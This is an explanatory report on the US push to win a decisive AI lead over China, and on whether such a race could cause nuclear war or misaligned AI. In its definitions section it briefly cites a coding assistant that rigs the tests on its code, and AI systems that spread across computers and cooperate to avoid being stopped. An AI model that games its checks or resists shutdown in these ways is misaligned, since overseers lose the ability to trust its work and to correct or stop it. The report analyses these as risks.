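# The risk of war and of misaligned AI in a race for a decisive lead

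## The strategy of winning a decisive AI lead, and who would run it

States, above all the United States and China, are competing in artificial intelligence (AI). Some American researchers, company executives and government advisers think that this competition will have a winner, and that the winner must be the United States, alone or with other democracies. They want the country to get far enough ahead to set the terms on which everyone else builds and uses AI. A government could pursue such a lead through its own project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s, or rely on systems built by private companies. Opponents warn that the attempt could start a war between nuclear powers, and that a country in a hurry might deploy AI systems that nobody controls.

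### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the example of a system that could do the job of anyone who works remotely. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might need a month to design a weapon that would take a national laboratory twenty years. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. The rapid progress that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold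 Aschenbrenner describes it as a hundred million AGIs making a decade's advances in a year.

A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in months. It becomes a decisive strategic advantage when its holder can impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. A state that could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines before any fired would be close to having such an advantage.

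An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. For example, a programming assistant is misaligned in a small way if its developers wanted code that works but it learns to rig the tests on its code. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop misaligned systems, for instance because the systems run on computers all over the world and cooperate to stay running.

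Advocates of the strategy use these words differently, so it is easy to misjudge what they propose to win. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, avoids "AGI" because he finds it imprecise. He writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system is well beyond a capable remote worker and closer to superintelligence.

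### The proposals

Aschenbrenner published his version in June 2024, mostly as a forecast. He expected the US government to react late and then act all at once, as it did with Covid in March 2020, and to have some form of AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading AI companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Superintelligence arrives by 2030. The government then uses it to strengthen the country's defences, rebuild its armed forces and keep superintelligence out of the hands of hostile states and terrorists.

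He borrows two models from the nuclear age for dealing with other countries. Close allies would pool their resources with the United States, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt. A wider group, including non-democracies, would get an offer like Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. These countries would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and receive a promise that the United States would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up superintelligence projects of their own.

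In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy" and credits the think tank RAND with working out much the same idea. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up its AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting advantage, "even just a temporary one", to achieve military superiority (the stick) and to offer a share in AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition than continuing it. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell apart.

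A month later the idea reached Congress, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of every supplier's queue. The commissioners define AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but add that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so their programme is also a race to superintelligence. Unlike Aschenbrenner and Amodei, they don't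 describe what the winner would do next.

### Why its advocates think it necessary

The main argument for seeking a decisive lead is the fear that an authoritarian state might win first. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that armed drones and surveillance run by AI would remove that limit, and that the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this kind of autocracy. He also worries about a "runaway advantage". Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever is ahead when AI can do this on its own may pull so far ahead that rivals never catch up.

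Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, put the point more bluntly when Axios (2025) asked him about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He granted that there were risks along the way and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He left for later the question of whether either government could control AGI.

AI models can also be stolen. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, so China could take a privately held American lead whenever it liked. He considers this reason enough for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly"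 penetrated already. If that is right, it is a strong argument for guarding the models but a weaker one for racing. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the race, want much the same security because stolen models would also undermine a halt.

Advocates also do not expect countries to cooperate soon. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Barnett and Scher answer that states could develop a way to enforce one, chiefly by monitoring the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. They concede that the political will was missing in 2025, and they list the feasibility of a halt first among the assumptions that readers may reject.

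Even if Amodei is right about this, the case for racing depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Barnett and Scher expect that a superintelligence built in a race would probably be misaligned, in which case it would make little difference whether Americans or Chinese had built it. Amodei thinks misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable on theoretical grounds, but he considers it a real risk that is "not trivial to address". Much of the disagreement over the strategy is about how likely misalignment is and how much hurry adds to the risk. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects on other grounds as well. He calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of its ethics.

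Amodei has supported the same strategy since 2024 but has grown more worried about the people who would carry it out. In his January 2026 essay, he still wants a democratic coalition to achieve "predominance in powerful AI" and contain the autocracies. He still opposes any sale of chips to China, now partly because delaying China would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. But he admits that care and speed are in "genuine tension". Among those who might use AI to seize power, he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

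In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic said the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping the evasion of export controls and the "distillation" of American models, meaning the training of a rival model on their outputs. The following month Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which treats the balance of power between state and society as a policy problem alongside geopolitics. It came with a call for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). Amodei has a stake in the outcome because his company is among those that would hold the lead, and critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

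### Who would be in charge

In a national project, the government directs the most advanced AI development by taking over companies, merging them or starting its own programme. In the company-led variant, private companies pursue the same decisive lead and the state relies on their systems. Barnett and Scher think the company-led variant could end the same way as a national project, with the United States using a military lead to force other countries into an agreement, but with chief executives or boards "largely in charge" along the way.

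Governments have many options between these two, and can combine them. Roughly in order of rising state control:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who holds the models | Who would use the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with few rules | Chief executives and boards | Investors and customers | The companies | The companies, and any government that buys access |
| Government contracts | Companies, with officials choosing what to buy | Investors, plus some public money | The companies, with versions on government systems | The armed forces, within the terms of the contract |
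| Security and access rules | Companies on research, officials on who may handle or use a model | Mostly investors | The companies, under state security standards | The companies and the state, with officials able to bar other users |
| State shareholding | Managers, with the state as one owner | Investors and the treasury | The company | Depends on the rights that come with the shares |
| One favoured company or joint venture | Managers and officials together | Largely the public | The company or venture, at secure sites | The state, through a supplier it cannot easily replace |
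| Takeover or state programme | Officials | Taxpayers | The state | The state, through its own chain of command |

Several of these arrangements already exist in some form. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). In that case, the state decided who could use a private company's models without owning any part of the company. A large stake would give the state a claim on profits and perhaps a seat on the board, but not necessarily any say over when a model is safe to release.

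A proposal's grand name can mislead readers about where it falls in this range. The Commission invoked the Manhattan Project, but Kuiken told Axios that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and noted that the bomb and the moon landing also relied on contracts with industry. Aschenbrenner compares his Project to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the large cloud companies. He concedes that this would be an unusual degree of private involvement for such a powerful weapon. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

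The expense would push any of these arrangements towards greater state involvement. Barnett and Scher estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, and the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner describes would be several times that share. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that a partnership formed only to preserve the American lead could become a full national project once the government decides that it wants a decisive strategic advantage.

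Whoever holds the models at that moment has great power. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the government, which is one of his main reasons for wanting a public chain of command. Amodei thinks companies are less dangerous than states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Both could be right at different times, because a company needs a government to turn a technical lead into power over other countries until its AI can replace soldiers and officials.

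### What has to go right

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US national project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. They are critics of such a project, but Aschenbrenner's own account of the task includes most of the same points.

1. The lead proves too small, and China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread, so that terrorists or rogue states get, say, a model that helps them make biological weapons.
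3. War breaks out or threatens. Russia might threaten nuclear war over an attempted intelligence explosion, or the United States and China might sabotage each other's programmes or come to blows.
4. The technology hits a limit. Progress might demand more computing power than the United States owns, or automated research might yield too little to keep progress going.
5. The AI is misaligned, either because the problem is too hard to solve or because the project rushes and botches an easy one.
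6. Superintelligence arrives but brings no decisive strategic advantage, for example because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Government fails. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or leaders hold the advantage and find that the steps needed to secure the world are politically impossible.

The project has to get past all seven. If it had a 90 percent chance at each, and the chances were independent, it would succeed 48 percent of the time. Real chances would not be independent. Good security, for instance, protects the lead and keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. But success at one point can also make another harder, because rivals have more reason to interfere as the United States gets closer to superintelligence.

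The failures also differ greatly in how much harm they would do. If the technology hits a limit, the United States has wasted a lot of money. A war between nuclear powers or a misaligned superintelligence would harm every country, including those that never joined the race, and Barnett and Scher expect both dangers in the company-led variant as well. This report therefore focuses on war and misalignment. Both risks depend partly on the size of the lead and whether it would be decisive.

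## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that a nuclear-armed country could resist a rival with far better AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and an economy that is tiny beside any of theirs. None of the three can safely invade it, because it could answer with nuclear weapons. If he is right, countries would have much less to gain from winning the race than its advocates hope, and much less to fear from losing it.

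### What would count as decisive

A lead in AI could bring several advantages that fall short of a decisive one. The smallest is a temporary technical edge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives the example of the US Navy, which was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so the United States could not dictate terms to it.

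Economic dominance lasts longer, but it does not neutralize nuclear weapons either. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over anything Russia would risk nuclear war for. If AI spread gradually through the economy, it might not even bring military dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that rivals would then have time to develop and adopt it too.

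Ordinary military superiority is worth more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that a country with this advantage would tend to win proxy wars and might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

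A lead in AI is decisive only if nuclear weapons no longer protect the other side. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to improve military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, and would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Some formal work assumes both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that the first country with an AGI it controls will dominate all others in every domain. Its conclusion that waiting does not make a country safer depends on this assumption.

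### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after an attack, called a second-strike capability. A rival could try to remove that ability by destroying the country's weapons, cutting communications between its leaders and forces, or shooting down the missiles it launches in retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and the ocean is noisy. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from many sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes one such system. Radar satellites would look for the wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within about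 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first of its own radar satellites in 2028.

The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. If it had a 95 percent chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by jamming sensors, using decoys that play recordings of submarines, or keeping its submarines in protected waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

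Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move often and hide in tunnels, under bridges and under netting. AI would have to find them in satellite images and track them until a missile arrived. This looks easier than finding submarines, because radar works well above water and a launcher is easy to destroy once found, but there are more launchers than submarines. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers would destroy them all about 37 percent of the time. AI could also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". The United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers, so a Chinese lead in finding them would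 do little against those countries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, even if some of the enemy's weapons survived. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States dropped after the 1980s because of its cost. The defence would have to stop nearly every warhead. If one submarine fired 200 warheads and the interceptors stopped 95 percent of them, ten would still land.

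The other side could add decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also bypass missile defence by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out drugs should expect to keep out nuclear devices. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

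The remaining target is the command systems that carry launch orders. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and an attacker might use it to block or corrupt those orders. Fearon proposes disconnecting the systems from outside networks more rigorously, combining encryption with codes on paper, and if necessary programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact. He adds that such an attack would only gain the attacker time, since the weapons would still exist. Pimpale also doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but he thinks AI could confuse or delay them. Even a short delay would matter if missiles from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

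Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of losing its leader to a drone attack might give more commanders that power, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either step would protect the second strike but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

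### Fearon's objections and the replies

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could make an attacker confident of success. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. AI could run simulations, but they would rest on guesses that nobody could check against real data. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons.

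Fearon also objects to answering every countermeasure by imagining an even more powerful AI. He says that if AI could brainwash the generals who guard nuclear weapons, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems. Even with a brilliant design for a weapon, someone still has to build factories, settle disputes between organisations, and train people or robots to use the weapon.

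In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. Speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but a poor basis for racing, because it doesn't show how large a lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues themselves oppose the race.

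Pimpale replies that a successful first strike is physically possible but has always been too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The attacker can overwhelm the defence because adding a missile costs less than stopping it. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more of them. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

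Pimpale's own figures point to a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing. But his interceptor example requires a hundredfold cut, and interceptors, however cheap, would not stop a bomb in a shipping container.

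Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their deterrents, and that AI could end this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives an example of how slowly deterrents adapt. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. But an attacker would also need time, because it would have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors in plain view. The defender could deploy decoys or disperse its launchers much sooner. The attacker would win only if AI sped up its factories as well as its research, and did so much faster than it did for the defender.

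### How far ahead the United States is

American models are only months ahead of the best published Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces than most skills that benchmarks test.

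China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that China would struggle to run as many copies of a model, or as many experiments, as the United States, even if its best model were nearly as good.

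Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead, since American companies have models they have not released. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it reviewed performance data on both released and unreleased models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

### What a few months are worth

METR's best-known measure shows what a lead of this size means in practice. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on its harder tasks. If a rival follows the same path some months behind, the leader can handle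 tasks longer by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ 3.6). For a leader at 27 hours, that gives:

| Lead | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of | Rival's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes |

The ratios between METR's time horizons are more reliable than the horizons' lengths in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

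All these figures describe tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own records of how their staff use AI in real work. At 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

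Unless AI progress accelerates further, neither a three-month nor a six-month lead looks decisive against a nuclear power. A country that can automate two-day projects while its rival can automate only one-day projects will write software faster and find more flaws in the rival's networks. Six months might be enough to prepare a damaging cyberattack, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Building a system that tracks every submarine would take longer, and the rival would have had the same AI for years by the time the system was ready.

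If the current trend continues, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would let the leader's AI do tasks ten to a hundred times as long as the rival's AI could, and would give the leader an enormous advantage in research. The leader would still have to turn that research into working hardware before the rival caught up or adapted.

### Whether AI research would widen the lead

The case for a decisive lead depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* calls fully automated AI research the most plausible path to dominance, in reply to critics who say the United States and China are only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise argues that a small lead could grow quickly once one side has automated its AI research.

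Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took eleven weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

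The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

How much a lead grows depends heavily on where the speedup falls in this range. Suppose a company starts three months ahead and then improves twice as fast as its rival. In a year it makes two years' progress at the rival's pace, and its lead grows from three months to fifteen. If it improves 1.4 times as fast, the lead grows to about eight months, and at 1.1 times to just over four. However, METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with Chinese companies. If AI speeds up research equally in both countries, the lead in months stays the same or even shrinks, because each side gets through the same work in less time.

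Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI is keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, but a steady pace would not widen anyone's lead.

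Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year if the trend continues. The weak results on research judgement are a reason for doubt, because an AI that writes code quickly but cannot tell which experiments are worth running will still need people to make the slowest decisions.

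### What would close the gap

Followers can advance more cheaply than by doing all the research themselves, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. An unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had, according to Reuters, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

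Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If an American company kept its best model for its own research, Chinese companies could not distill it, and the lead could grow without anyone outside noticing. Theft would still work, although a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model. Open-weight models also narrow the gap, because they give every developer a strong starting point and an assistant for its own research.

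Slow production and procurement also give rivals time, because they delay the use of better AI to produce better weapons, though they do not shorten the lead itself. The United States, for example, could be a year ahead in AI and still wait a decade for a submarine. Fearon expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and he thinks that depends more on politics and organisation than on having the best model.

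### A decisive lead and a feared one

A rival could act before the lead is decisive. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for the risk of war than how quickly it is really arriving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence.

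Fearon's best argument is that an attacker cannot test a first strike in advance, which is a strong reason not to try one. This is little comfort, because the defender cannot test its deterrent either. If the United States learned to track Chinese submarines, it would keep this secret, so Chinese leaders could never rule it out. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, even before anyone has completed the systems they fear.

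Beijing would have to judge an American lead from incomplete evidence. It can see benchmark scores for public models and read that METR thinks Anthropic has doubled its pace, but it cannot see the unreleased models or most of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If it overestimates the lead, it may take great risks to stop a programme that could never have disarmed it. Washington could also overestimate its lead and press demands on a nuclear power that can still refuse them.

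## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

If China's leaders believed that an American AI programme would soon leave their country defenceless, they could offer trade concessions or arms control in return for limits on the programme before they considered an attack. The US government would have good reason to negotiate, because a war would be terrible for the United States too. Political scientists have a theory of why such bargains can fail even between sensible governments, and it is the main theoretical reason to think that a race for a decisive lead could end in war.

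### Why a deal usually exists

Fearon (1995) set out the modern version of the theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, three decades before he wrote about AI. He imagines two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Unequal strength shifts the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it. If one player would win 80 percent of the time, a deal must give that player between $60 and $100.

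Governments nevertheless go to war, and Fearon finds two main reasons why rational ones might. They may misjudge each other, because each has military secrets and an incentive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they understand each other perfectly but can't rely on a deal because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it. Courts and police can enforce a contract within a country, but nobody can enforce a deal between two great powers.

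Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that war over a prize that cannot be divided also comes from a commitment problem. A decisive lead in AI is such a prize, since two countries cannot both be supreme. Fighting over it amounts to a very destructive lottery. The two sides could instead hold an ordinary lottery with the same odds and avoid the deaths and expense of war. But the loser would still have its army and no reason to hand over the prize, so neither side could count on the other to honor the result.

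### How a shift in power removes the deal

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, say every year. They value next year's prize at δ times this year's, where δ is a number below 1. One state is declining. If it attacks now, it wins with probability p and keeps the whole prize from then on, but the war costs it c. A prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1−δ), so attacking now is worth

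p/(1−δ) − c

After this year, the declining state's chance of winning a war falls by Δ. From then on, the rising state has no reason to offer it more than it could get by fighting, which is

V = the larger of 0 and (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c

V cannot be negative because the declining state can always give in without a fight. The rising state may want to be generous to avoid being attacked, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δV to the declining state, which attacks when

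p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δV

Apart from the floor at 0, this is Fearon's own condition, rearranged.

As an invented example, let p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. The prize is then worth 10 in total. Each state would get 5 if the two could agree to split it equally forever, while attacking now is worth only 4.

| Fall in the chance of winning (Δ) | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
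|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | Attack |

The break-even point is a fall of just under 7 percentage points. If the fall is larger, the declining state attacks, even though both sides would be better off with the equal split, because it knows the rising state will stop honouring the split once it is stronger.

How fast power shifts matters as much as how far it shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.3 over six years, in steps of 0.05, peace holds because each year the rising state can compensate it for the next small loss. The same fall in a single year leads to war. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would gain by not fighting. He finds the same logic in surprise attacks. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance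 to strike first, and if the advantage of striking first is large enough, that alone can make negotiating too dangerous.

Nuclear weapons lower the value of attacking. Take the fall of 0.4, where peace is worth 1 and attacking is worth 4, and suppose that an attack has a probability e of escalating to a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 100 for the declining state. Attacking is now worth 4 − 100e, so it is better than peace only if e is below 3 percent. But suppose the declining state also sees a 20 percent chance that losing the race will mean a loss of 100, because the winner destroys or subjugates it. That loss would come a year later, so it reduces the value of peace by 0.9 × 20 = 18, to −17. The declining state would now accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 21 percent.

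The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker and that both know the odds, the size of the shift and its timing. It also assumes that war settles everything for good, and that an attack removes the danger of losing the race even if the attacker loses the war. If a lost war left that danger in place, the limit would fall from 21 to 12 percent. In the example, only an attack can lead to nuclear war, but in reality a tense peace could too. Leaders also have their own interests, which may differ from their country's. Powell shows that a faction that expects victory to keep it in office may choose a war that leaves its country worse off. Since the costs of 100 are arbitrary, the example can show what pushes a state towards attack but not how likely an attack is.

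### How fast AI would shift power

Katzke and Futerman apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. They assume, as people who want to race already do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a rival to consider war, because the rival would see the American programme as a threat to its existence. They do not argue that the beliefs themselves are true.

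The speed of the shift is the first thing to check. A "period" in the model is the time two governments need to notice a change and agree on new terms. If that takes a year or two, and an intelligence explosion fits a decade of research into one year, as Aschenbrenner expects, most of the shift would happen within a single period, too fast for a series of small concessions to keep up. But the model concerns the chance of winning a war, which also depends on weapons that take years to build. The need to build them would slow the shift, leaving more time to bargain but also more time to attack.

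The argument also holds only if the state falling behind can see the shift coming. Katzke and Futerman assume a sudden leap, but a leap that nobody saw coming would be over before anyone could start a preventive war. The dangerous case is one where the lagging state can see that the leap is close but can no longer catch up. Rendall and colleagues likewise think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

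### Fear for survival

Fearon argues that declining states start preventive wars because they fear the peace they would later have to accept. In most such wars, their survival was not at stake. In his account, the United States went to war over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining control of so much oil that it could dictate terms, and nobody expected Iraq to invade America. In 1914, Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have promised not to, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

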